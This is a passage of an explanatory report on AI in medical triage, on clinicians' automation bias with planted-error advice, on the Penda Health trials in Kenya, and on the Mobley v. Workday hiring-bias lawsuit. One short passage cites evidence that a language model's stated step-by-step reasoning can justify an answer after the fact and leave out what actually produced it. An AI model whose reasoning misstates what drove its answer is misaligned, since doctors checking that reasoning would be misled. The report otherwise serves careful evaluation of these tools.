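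| Model | Emergency care advised, letter | Emergency care advised, own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would have appeared unable to recognise this emergency in a test that allowed only letter answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite work on smaller open models that may help explain the gap. In those models, internal features that respond to medical content were active while the model read the case, whichever answer format it had to use, but inactive when it picked a letter.

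In an earlier version of their paper, the team had argued that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors. They dropped that general claim after testing six models on the 60 original vignettes, varying the wording of the patient's message and the form of the answer. A physician who had not seen the models' answers checked whether the rewritten messages kept the same facts and urgency, and the team replaced eight that did not. Two language models then converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale.

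| Patient's message | Form of answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text did not improve accuracy, and the format closest to a real question to a chatbot scored lowest. The result from the team's own asthma case also did not recur on the original asthma vignette without measurements. On that vignette, the six models advised emergency care in 4 of 12 responses in the original format and in none of the 12 when they answered a patient-style message in their own words.

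The 50% in the last row is close to the original 52%, but it may partly reflect how the answers were scored. Every answer counted in that 50% received the rating "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale has no level for "today", and the two judging models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. When the models answered the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

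Fraile Navarro and colleagues can show that the measured error rate depends on the format, but not how much of the change is in the advice itself. Each format produced a new answer, and a model that must pick one letter may become more cautious, so they do not conclude that the advice was the same and only the scoring differed.

The correct answers are also open to dispute. The team asked a physician to review 23 answers, mostly difficult ones. The physician rated 20 of them as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. One doctor's view of so few answers is weak evidence that the advice is safe, but it means some of the recorded errors may be disagreements between doctors.

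Of the two studies, only Ramaswamy and colleagues' tested ChatGPT Health. It gives good grounds to distrust the tool's advice on a worsening asthma attack, at least as the tool stood in January 2026, but not to say that it misses half of all emergencies. The replication tested other models, so it cannot show that ChatGPT Health's advice is safe, and those models also did badly in every format on the asthma vignette that left out measurements. On the unaltered versions of the four emergency vignettes, ChatGPT Health made one error in four, which is not far from the other models' 16.7% given how few responses there are.

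The replication also gives reason for continued concern about remarks that play down a patient's symptoms. On the original ketoacidosis vignette without laboratory results, Claude Opus 4.6 advised emergency care in all eight variants where nobody played down the symptoms but in only one of the eight where somebody did. GPT-5.2 advised it in all 16. These are single runs, but such a weakness would matter more than the shifts among borderline cases because the case is a clear emergency.

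Neither group let the patient reply. When the models answered the patient-style messages in free text, 37% of responses included at least one question, and 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model did not have. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose giving the patient scripted replies, so that a model gets answers to its questions before anyone scores its advice. This would test OpenAI's claim more fairly, but it would not show whether a frightened person at home measures her ketones correctly and acts on the result.

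The instructions that a developer places before the patient's message can also change how often a model gives acceptable advice. The team told the models to reason like an experienced frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. With this instruction, the share of patient-style messages that received acceptable advice rose from 74.2% to 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant and fell from 80.8% to 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each result with the instruction comes from one run, but a hospital that buys a triage tool should probably test the complete product, and retest it whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions.

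### Stigmatising details in the patient's record

Changing the answer format tests whether a model's advice depends on something that should not matter. Researchers can test facts about the patient in the same way with a paired-input test, which changes one detail of a case and checks whether the recommendation changes, as others have done with names on résumés. Because the two inputs are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in the output must come from that detail.

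UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes such a test, published in npj Digital Medicine, which used real emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. The researchers paired patients who looked about equally sick on arrival, but one of whom turned out to be sicker. They asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and which should be seen first. All three picked the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance.

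The researchers then added details to the records, such as a history of substance use or frequent visits, to see how the choices changed. In some cases, details unrelated to the immediate problem led the models to give lower priority to patients who later deteriorated seriously. Describing patients as frequent users of the emergency department or mentioning past psychiatric emergencies had some of the strongest effects. The first author, Philip Jarrett, said that stigmatising language can steer clinicians away from the patients who need care most.

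The researchers knew what had happened to the patients, so they could tell when a changed ranking was worse. A test on invented cases can show only that a ranking changed.

An overall accuracy figure could fail to reveal this kind of error. Suppose that in 70 of 100 pairs, a model correctly picks the patient who will deteriorate. Adding "17 visits in the past 12 months" to that patient's record lowers the figure to 60, and adding it to the other patient's record raises it to 80. If frequent visitors are equally common among both kinds of patient, the average stays at 70. A hospital that checked only the average would see no problem, even though frequent visitors who were about to deteriorate would wait longer than other patients in the same danger.

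Some of the comparisons changed medical facts as well as tone. The researchers compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Injecting heroin that day carries its own risks, including overdose and infection, so a model can reasonably treat the two patients differently. But it should not give the second patient lower priority, as these models did, because recent injection suggests more danger.

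Frequent visits are harder to judge. In real records, they might be associated with a lower risk of deterioration, because some frequent visitors come with minor complaints, or with a higher risk, because others are chronically ill. When researchers add frequent visits to a record, they break any such link, so a model that had learned the true average risk would make errors in the test that it might make less often in practice. A hospital could check whether the link exists by comparing outcomes for frequent and infrequent visitors who arrived equally sick. Even if frequent visitors had a lower risk on average, that would be a poor reason to make a patient wait if her symptoms point to danger.

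*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested language models on emergency cases with 32 kinds of patient detail added, each in a positive and a negative form, and reports discriminatory behaviour. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews the decisions of the most advanced models. Clinicians often use such language unintentionally, and it is known to skew the decisions of other clinicians who read it.

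That makes a nurse a weaker safeguard against these errors than against random ones. If the phrase that lowers a patient in the model's ranking makes her rank the patient lower too, she will tend to agree with the model when it is wrong. Removing all such details from the record would solve the problem but would also remove some useful medical information. A hospital could instead run the model twice, with and without the sensitive details, and ask a nurse to reassess the patient whenever the ranking changes. This would not show which ranking was right, but it would direct attention to the patients most exposed to this error.

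### Better rankings and better outcomes

There is also evidence that AI can help with triage. In a JAMA Network Open study reported by Healthcare Dive, a language model read pairs of patient histories from an emergency department and picked the more urgent case 89% of the time, about as often as a physician did on a subset of the pairs. This task was easier than the one in the stigma test because the patients in each pair differed in urgency from the start.

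The evidence is broader for other kinds of AI. In the Journal of Medical Internet Research, Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage. Four of them measured how well AI models predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults in emergency departments, and their pooled AUROC was 0.874. Results varied considerably between studies, and a new study in a similar setting would likely find an AUROC between about 0.80 and 0.92. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI models' AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of the alternative.

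The AUROC doesn't determine which threshold an emergency department should use. To show what the ranking might mean in practice, Ashour projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. For a department with 50,000 visits a year, that would be 60 to 190 fewer missed cases and 225 to 600 more false alarms each year. These figures are projections from assumed rates and thresholds, not results observed in patients. If they held, many departments would probably accept the trade.

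The review reports that with tele-triage, in which staff assess patients remotely, patients waited 15% to 40% less time for a clinical assessment and fewer left before anyone saw them. Because staff made these assessments, the gains are not evidence for an AI model's judgment.

Tests of newer language models still often rely on written cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 50 vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Some vignettes were atypical cases with misleading cues, which are harder than textbook emergencies, but the models still received a complete written description of each patient. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji describes triage in real situations as the decisive test of AI tools for patients, and he thinks human clinicians currently do better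 at it.

Even a model that ranks real patients correctly may not improve their health. It has to identify patients whom staff would otherwise have left waiting, which the original sepsis score seldom did at Michigan. The department then needs a free bed or a doctor who can act on the warning, and earlier treatment has to help with the patient's condition. The nurse must also accept the model's correct rankings and reject its wrong ones. Ashour concludes that good discrimination does not establish better patient outcomes, and recommends testing the models prospectively at several hospitals and checking their calibration in each patient group before routine use.

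## Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

Hospitals that use AI for triage or diagnosis usually rely on a doctor or nurse to reject its bad recommendations. To test this safeguard, researchers give clinicians advice that contains planted errors and count how many they miss. Doctors in these experiments often follow the wrong advice, even after training in the limits of AI. In the Kenyan clinics where researchers have most closely studied AI use with real patients, the more common problem was that clinicians ignored good advice.

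### Forty-four physicians and six cases

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, published in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult the usual reference sources and a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each case. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

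Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. The preprint reports a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

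Bad advice probably lowered scores by more than 14 points per case, because that average includes three cases where the advice was sound. If the errors did no harm on those three, scores on the other three were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only them, they lost about 40 points on each case with bad advice. These estimates are rough because each group had 22 physicians.

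The comparison group received error-free advice rather than no advice, so the 28-point difference combines the benefit of good advice with the damage from bad advice, and the trial cannot separate them. Suppose physicians score 85 on a case with good advice and 57 with bad advice. If they would have scored 75 on their own, good advice added 10 points and bad advice took away 18. If they would have scored 60, good advice added 25 and bad advice took away 3.

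Other research suggests that clinicians can perform worse with bad advice than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also says that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but this figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

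### Radiologists and a simulated AI

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, shows how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

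| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three experience groups were within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was correct would therefore have little idea which of its radiologists could catch an error.

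### How researchers measure automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish omission errors, where the user misses something the system did not flag, from commission errors, where the user follows a wrong recommendation. Experiments with planted errors mostly test for commission errors.

A doctor who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so a stricter measure counts only "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgment. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do it again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate beside them. The AI improved accuracy overall, but the rate of negative consultations was about 7%. The AI may not have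 caused all of these reversals, because people who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

These rates are not directly comparable with the larger losses in the mammogram experiment, because the mammogram figures cover only cases where the suggestion was wrong. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients and the AI is wrong about ten of them. On her own, she would have been right about eight of those ten, but she follows the AI on four of the eight. Negative consultations then make up only 4% of her cases, although she has abandoned half of the correct judgments that the AI contradicted. The rate can be low because the AI is seldom wrong, even if the doctor is not good at catching its errors.

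When the judgment is a number, researchers can also measure how far advice moves it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI suggests 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which the average weight was 0.54. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's first estimate did. The weight does not show whether pathologists were right to change their answers, since moving towards a correct estimate is an improvement.

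Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, in line with the mammogram results. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is not good evidence that she has checked it.

### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

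Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians with systematically biased AI models. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues' summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. This may be because each explanation covers only one patient. Bokov and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations from language models made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

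The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers neither added errors to GPT-4's advice nor corrected the ones it made.

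| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct.)

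Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list of five, but not in comparison with a single diagnosis. Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also made it slightly more accurate. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They note that this restriction also excludes cases where AI support made a larger difference.

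The list of five diagnoses did worst at protecting radiologists from errors, even though doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. The difference in the table is large, but some of it could come from the cases themselves, because the model's first choice was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always in the same ones.

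Step-by-step reasoning can also fail as a safeguard because a doctor may check every step and find nothing wrong. Bokov and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's stated reasoning can justify an answer after the fact and leave out the information that actually led to it.

### Who should give the first opinion

A hospital can show a doctor the AI's recommendation before she forms a view or after she records one. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised by Bokov and colleagues, both orders improved diagnostic performance compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either order.

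Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which older diagnostic software helped doctors much more when it made suggestions before they had formed a hypothesis. This favors showing the AI's opinion early, but wrong suggestions probably also have more influence then. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and also reports signs of overreliance.

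Less experienced people may gain the most from early advice and also have the most trouble judging it. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students benefited most from AI when their own accuracy was weakest, but did not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence.

Even if asking the doctor first does not improve accuracy, it leaves a record of what she thought before she saw the AI's recommendation. Once the correct diagnosis is known, the hospital can count how often the recommendation led her to correct a mistake and how often it led her to abandon a right answer. If she sees the recommendation first, the record shows only that she agreed with it.

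### Ratings from three other models

The Lahore group next tested a way to warn doctors about doubtful advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

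Qazi and colleagues report that the physicians with the added information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true gain could therefore be very small or nearly as large as the loss in the first trial.

This trial had no group that received error-free advice or worked without AI, so it cannot show how much harm the flawed advice still caused after physicians saw the ratings. The first trial used different physicians and a different version of ChatGPT, so dividing 7.6 by that trial's 14.0 does not give a reliable estimate of the share of harm the ratings removed, which would be about half. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the general information about ChatGPT's accuracy.

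Planted errors may also make the rating models look more useful than they would be in practice. The researchers made these errors deliberately, so there was no particular reason for the three models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models may make the same one and give it a green light. A doctor who had doubts about the recommendation might then drop them.

### Live use at Penda Health in Kenya

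Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship. Since 2025, a tool called AI Consult has used GPT-4o to check officers' notes as they complete each part of the record. It shows green for no concern, yellow for an optional warning, and red for a message that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can still ignore.

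The officer therefore gives an opinion before the AI does. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda moved the check earlier, to when an officer finishes a section of the notes.

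Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed samples of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool averted a diagnostic error in about one of every 18 visits, which implies that about a third of visits without it contained one. But 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group later said they did not feel better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many illnesses in primary care get better regardless of the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, so an independent test was valuable.

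In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a cluster-randomised trial. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and each patient was in the same group as the officer who treated them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

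After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, possibly because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 of 1,489 patients saw an officer with the tool, so a high failure rate there would make the tool look worse in the raw figures. The trial's designers had planned for a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect. The estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

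A 14-day outcome could also miss some benefits, such as finding a condition that might not cause a recorded failure within that time. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report about a Penda clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credited AI Consult and said she would otherwise have sent the child home. One officer's account cannot show how often this happens.

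### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

In the Penda trial, a panel of six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the AI group. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel judged that the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Only 82 alerts gave neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel considered safe. Most of the unjustified decisions were therefore probably failures to act fully on good advice, the opposite of automation bias. This may help explain why the tool had no clear effect on patients' recovery.

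Agweyu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when officers clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, they reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Officers left their notes unchanged after receiving the advice in 62% of the records, and the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%.

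Korom and colleagues describe Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the same version, which found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, fewer than one in a thousand audits of that size would find none. Probably the two groups of reviewers defined harm differently, or the cases differed. A hospital that relies on an error rate from its vendor or its own quality team should find out what the reviewers counted as harmful.

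A different live trial found no sign that doctors copied an AI's conclusions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier then did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. This is weaker evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content than the researchers suggest when they call it compelling, because a doctor who copied a conclusion she would have reached anyway would leave no trace in the notes.

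Clinicians have followed wrong automated advice in real practice too. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. The Penda results therefore do not show that automation bias disappears outside the laboratory. The Penda tool criticises what a clinician has already written, and it may be easier to ignore criticism than to reject a ready-made answer.

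### From planted errors to everyday harm

The harm from wrong advice depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. The advice contained planted errors for half of the cases in the Lahore trials and for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. At Penda, the panel found fault with about 4% of the red alerts.

Suppose a share p of the advice is wrong, good advice adds b points to a doctor's score and bad advice takes away h points. Then:

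average effect of the tool = (1 − p) × b − p × h

In the earlier example, good advice added 10 points (b) and bad advice took away 18 (h). If half the advice is wrong, the tool lowers the average score by 4 points. If 5% is wrong, it raises the score by 8.6 points. The tool breaks even when the share of wrong advice is b / (b + h), or about 36% in this example. The first Lahore trial gives an estimate of b + h, about 28 points, but not of b alone, so its results are not enough to calculate the break-even point.

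Experiments that use written cases may also overstate the harm from each wrong recommendation, because they don't let doctors correct an error by ordering a test or seeing the patient again when symptoms worsen, as they could in a clinic. But experiments may understate the harm if obvious mistakes in the first few recommendations make doctors suspicious of the rest. In a clinic where the AI is right for weeks at a time, doctors have less reason to stay alert. More accurate models would make errors rarer, but they could also make doctors less likely to catch the ones that remain.

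A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if they occur in difficult cases where the doctor is also unsure. Most planted-error experiments also leave out omission errors. The Penda panel's review of alerts has the same gap. It covered only red alerts, so it missed any case where the tool showed green while an officer overlooked a serious illness.

Even a low error rate can affect many patients. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, and by the end of Korom and colleagues' study about 35% of visits in the AI group triggered a red alert. If every officer used the tool and 4.2% of those alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, the clinics would get about 15 such alerts a day. Officers would not follow all of this advice, and not all of it would cause harm.

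Errors that fall mainly on one kind of patient can do serious damage even when the average effect is good. In the example with 5% wrong advice, suppose all the errors concern one tenth of the patients. Half of the advice about those patients is wrong, so the tool lowers doctors' scores on them by 4 points and raises scores on the other patients by 10. The average gain is still 8.6 points, the same as if the errors had fallen at random.

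## Résumé screening and the Workday lawsuit

If the software ranks a good applicant too low, the recruiter may never open the file, whereas a doctor who receives wrong advice still has the patient in front of her. The applicant gets a short rejection email or no reply.

The most closely watched American lawsuit over résumé-screening software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Experiments give clearer evidence of how AI can misjudge résumés, but they tested general-purpose language models or simulated advice, not Workday's product.

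### Mobley's claims and Workday's denial

Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff, payroll and recruitment. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and that every employer turned him down. Judge Rita Lin recounts in her first major ruling, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), that one of the jobs closely matched the work he was already doing as a contractor at Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

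The case now rests on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. To win on age, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learn from an employer's existing staff and so favour applicants who resemble those staff. If he is right, the tools have a badly chosen proxy target, like the one at the hypothetical Eastgate hospital, because an applicant can resemble existing staff without being good at the job.

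Workday denies all of this. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that the company's tools do not make hiring decisions, customers keep full control, and the technology uses only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. Even if the last point is true, it does not rule out disparate impact. The care-management score did not use race either, and it still ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients. Mobley's résumé shows that he graduated from Morehouse in 1995, and any system that has learned to use such details can infer his race and approximate age from them.

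### The rulings so far

In July 2024, Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Workday had argued that the discrimination laws do not apply to a software vendor. Lin agreed that Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday was an employment agency, but she accepted that it could be liable as an agent of the employers, since an employer cannot escape liability by delegating its hiring. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible case, so the ruling did not test whether the software was biased.

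On 16 May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over hear about the case and join it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the standard for this step is low, close to a plausibility test, and the only consequence of certification is that potential members receive a notice. Workday argued that nobody could belong to the collective because its software does not recommend applicants. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

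The collective could be very large. Workday stated in its filings that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period (quoted in Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025), but the figure does not show how many of those applications an AI feature scored.

Workday then argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Lin rejected this argument in early 2026, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let the company appeal on the age claim before the rest of the case was finished, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

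Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt mostly with which claims the plaintiffs could add. Maatman, Brown and Underwood go through it point by point in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin allowed claims under California's employment law, even for applicants and jobs outside California, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, to argue that the software may treat medical leave, or a pattern of treatment and recovery, as a sign of poor health. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it, without deciding whether such bias exists.

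The court did not approve a class action in its June ruling, though some press coverage, including ITPro's, gave that impression. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reported in September that the plaintiffs had asked for class status in a motion covering age, sex, disability and race. They argue that Workday applied the same screening logic for all its customers, so a court can decide once for everybody whether the tools produce unequal outcomes. Private lawsuits like this one matter more now because a 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. Lawyers discuss that change in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

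Workday replied on 10 November 2026 with two filings that opposed class status and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that the case involves three separate features built by two companies, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that any of these features scored the great majority of the 15,000.

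Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe being rejected or ignored in the same way by 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and by nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence in either direction. Suppose employers without the tool interview 3% of older applicants, and a biased tool lowers this to 2%. Older applicants lose a third of their interviews, but their rejection rate rises only from 97% to 98%. A few applicants' accounts of their job searches would look the same in both cases.

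The argument that each customer configures the software differently is stronger. If some employers ignored the scores while others rejected everyone rated "low", the same answer might not apply to all of them. In 2025, Lin held that the plaintiffs did not yet have to address such differences, but the test for keeping the collective together is stricter.

### Why a rejected applicant can rarely see the error

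Mobley recalls in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* that he began to suspect software when a rejection arrived at about 1:30 a.m. on a weekend. An email at that hour suggests automation, though not necessarily AI. A simple rule that rejects anyone who answers "no" to a question about a required licence could also send a rejection at that hour. The time of the email also doesn't show whether the applicant's age or race played any part.

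Most applicants have even less information, because they do not see their scores or the other applications. Many do not know that an employer uses AI, and experts quoted by Reuters give this as a reason there have been so few lawsuits (published in French by Boursorama as *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*).

A long run of rejections is also weaker evidence of bias than it feels. If an applicant has an independent 3% chance of an interview from each application, he has about a 5% chance of getting none from 100. If a biased tool lowers the chance to 2%, this rises to 13%. The run is nearly three times as likely with the biased tool, but many people who face no bias will have the same experience. To tell whether the tool is biased, an applicant would need to see how it treats thousands of others.

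In the Workday case, even the plaintiffs' lawyers have had trouble getting such data. Workday tests its products for bias, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it did not have to hand over the test data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's attorneys had selected it to give legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some of the customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The plaintiffs did get Workday's diversity reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

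Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. Nobody outside Workday and its customers has the kind of linked records that exposed the bias in the care-management score.

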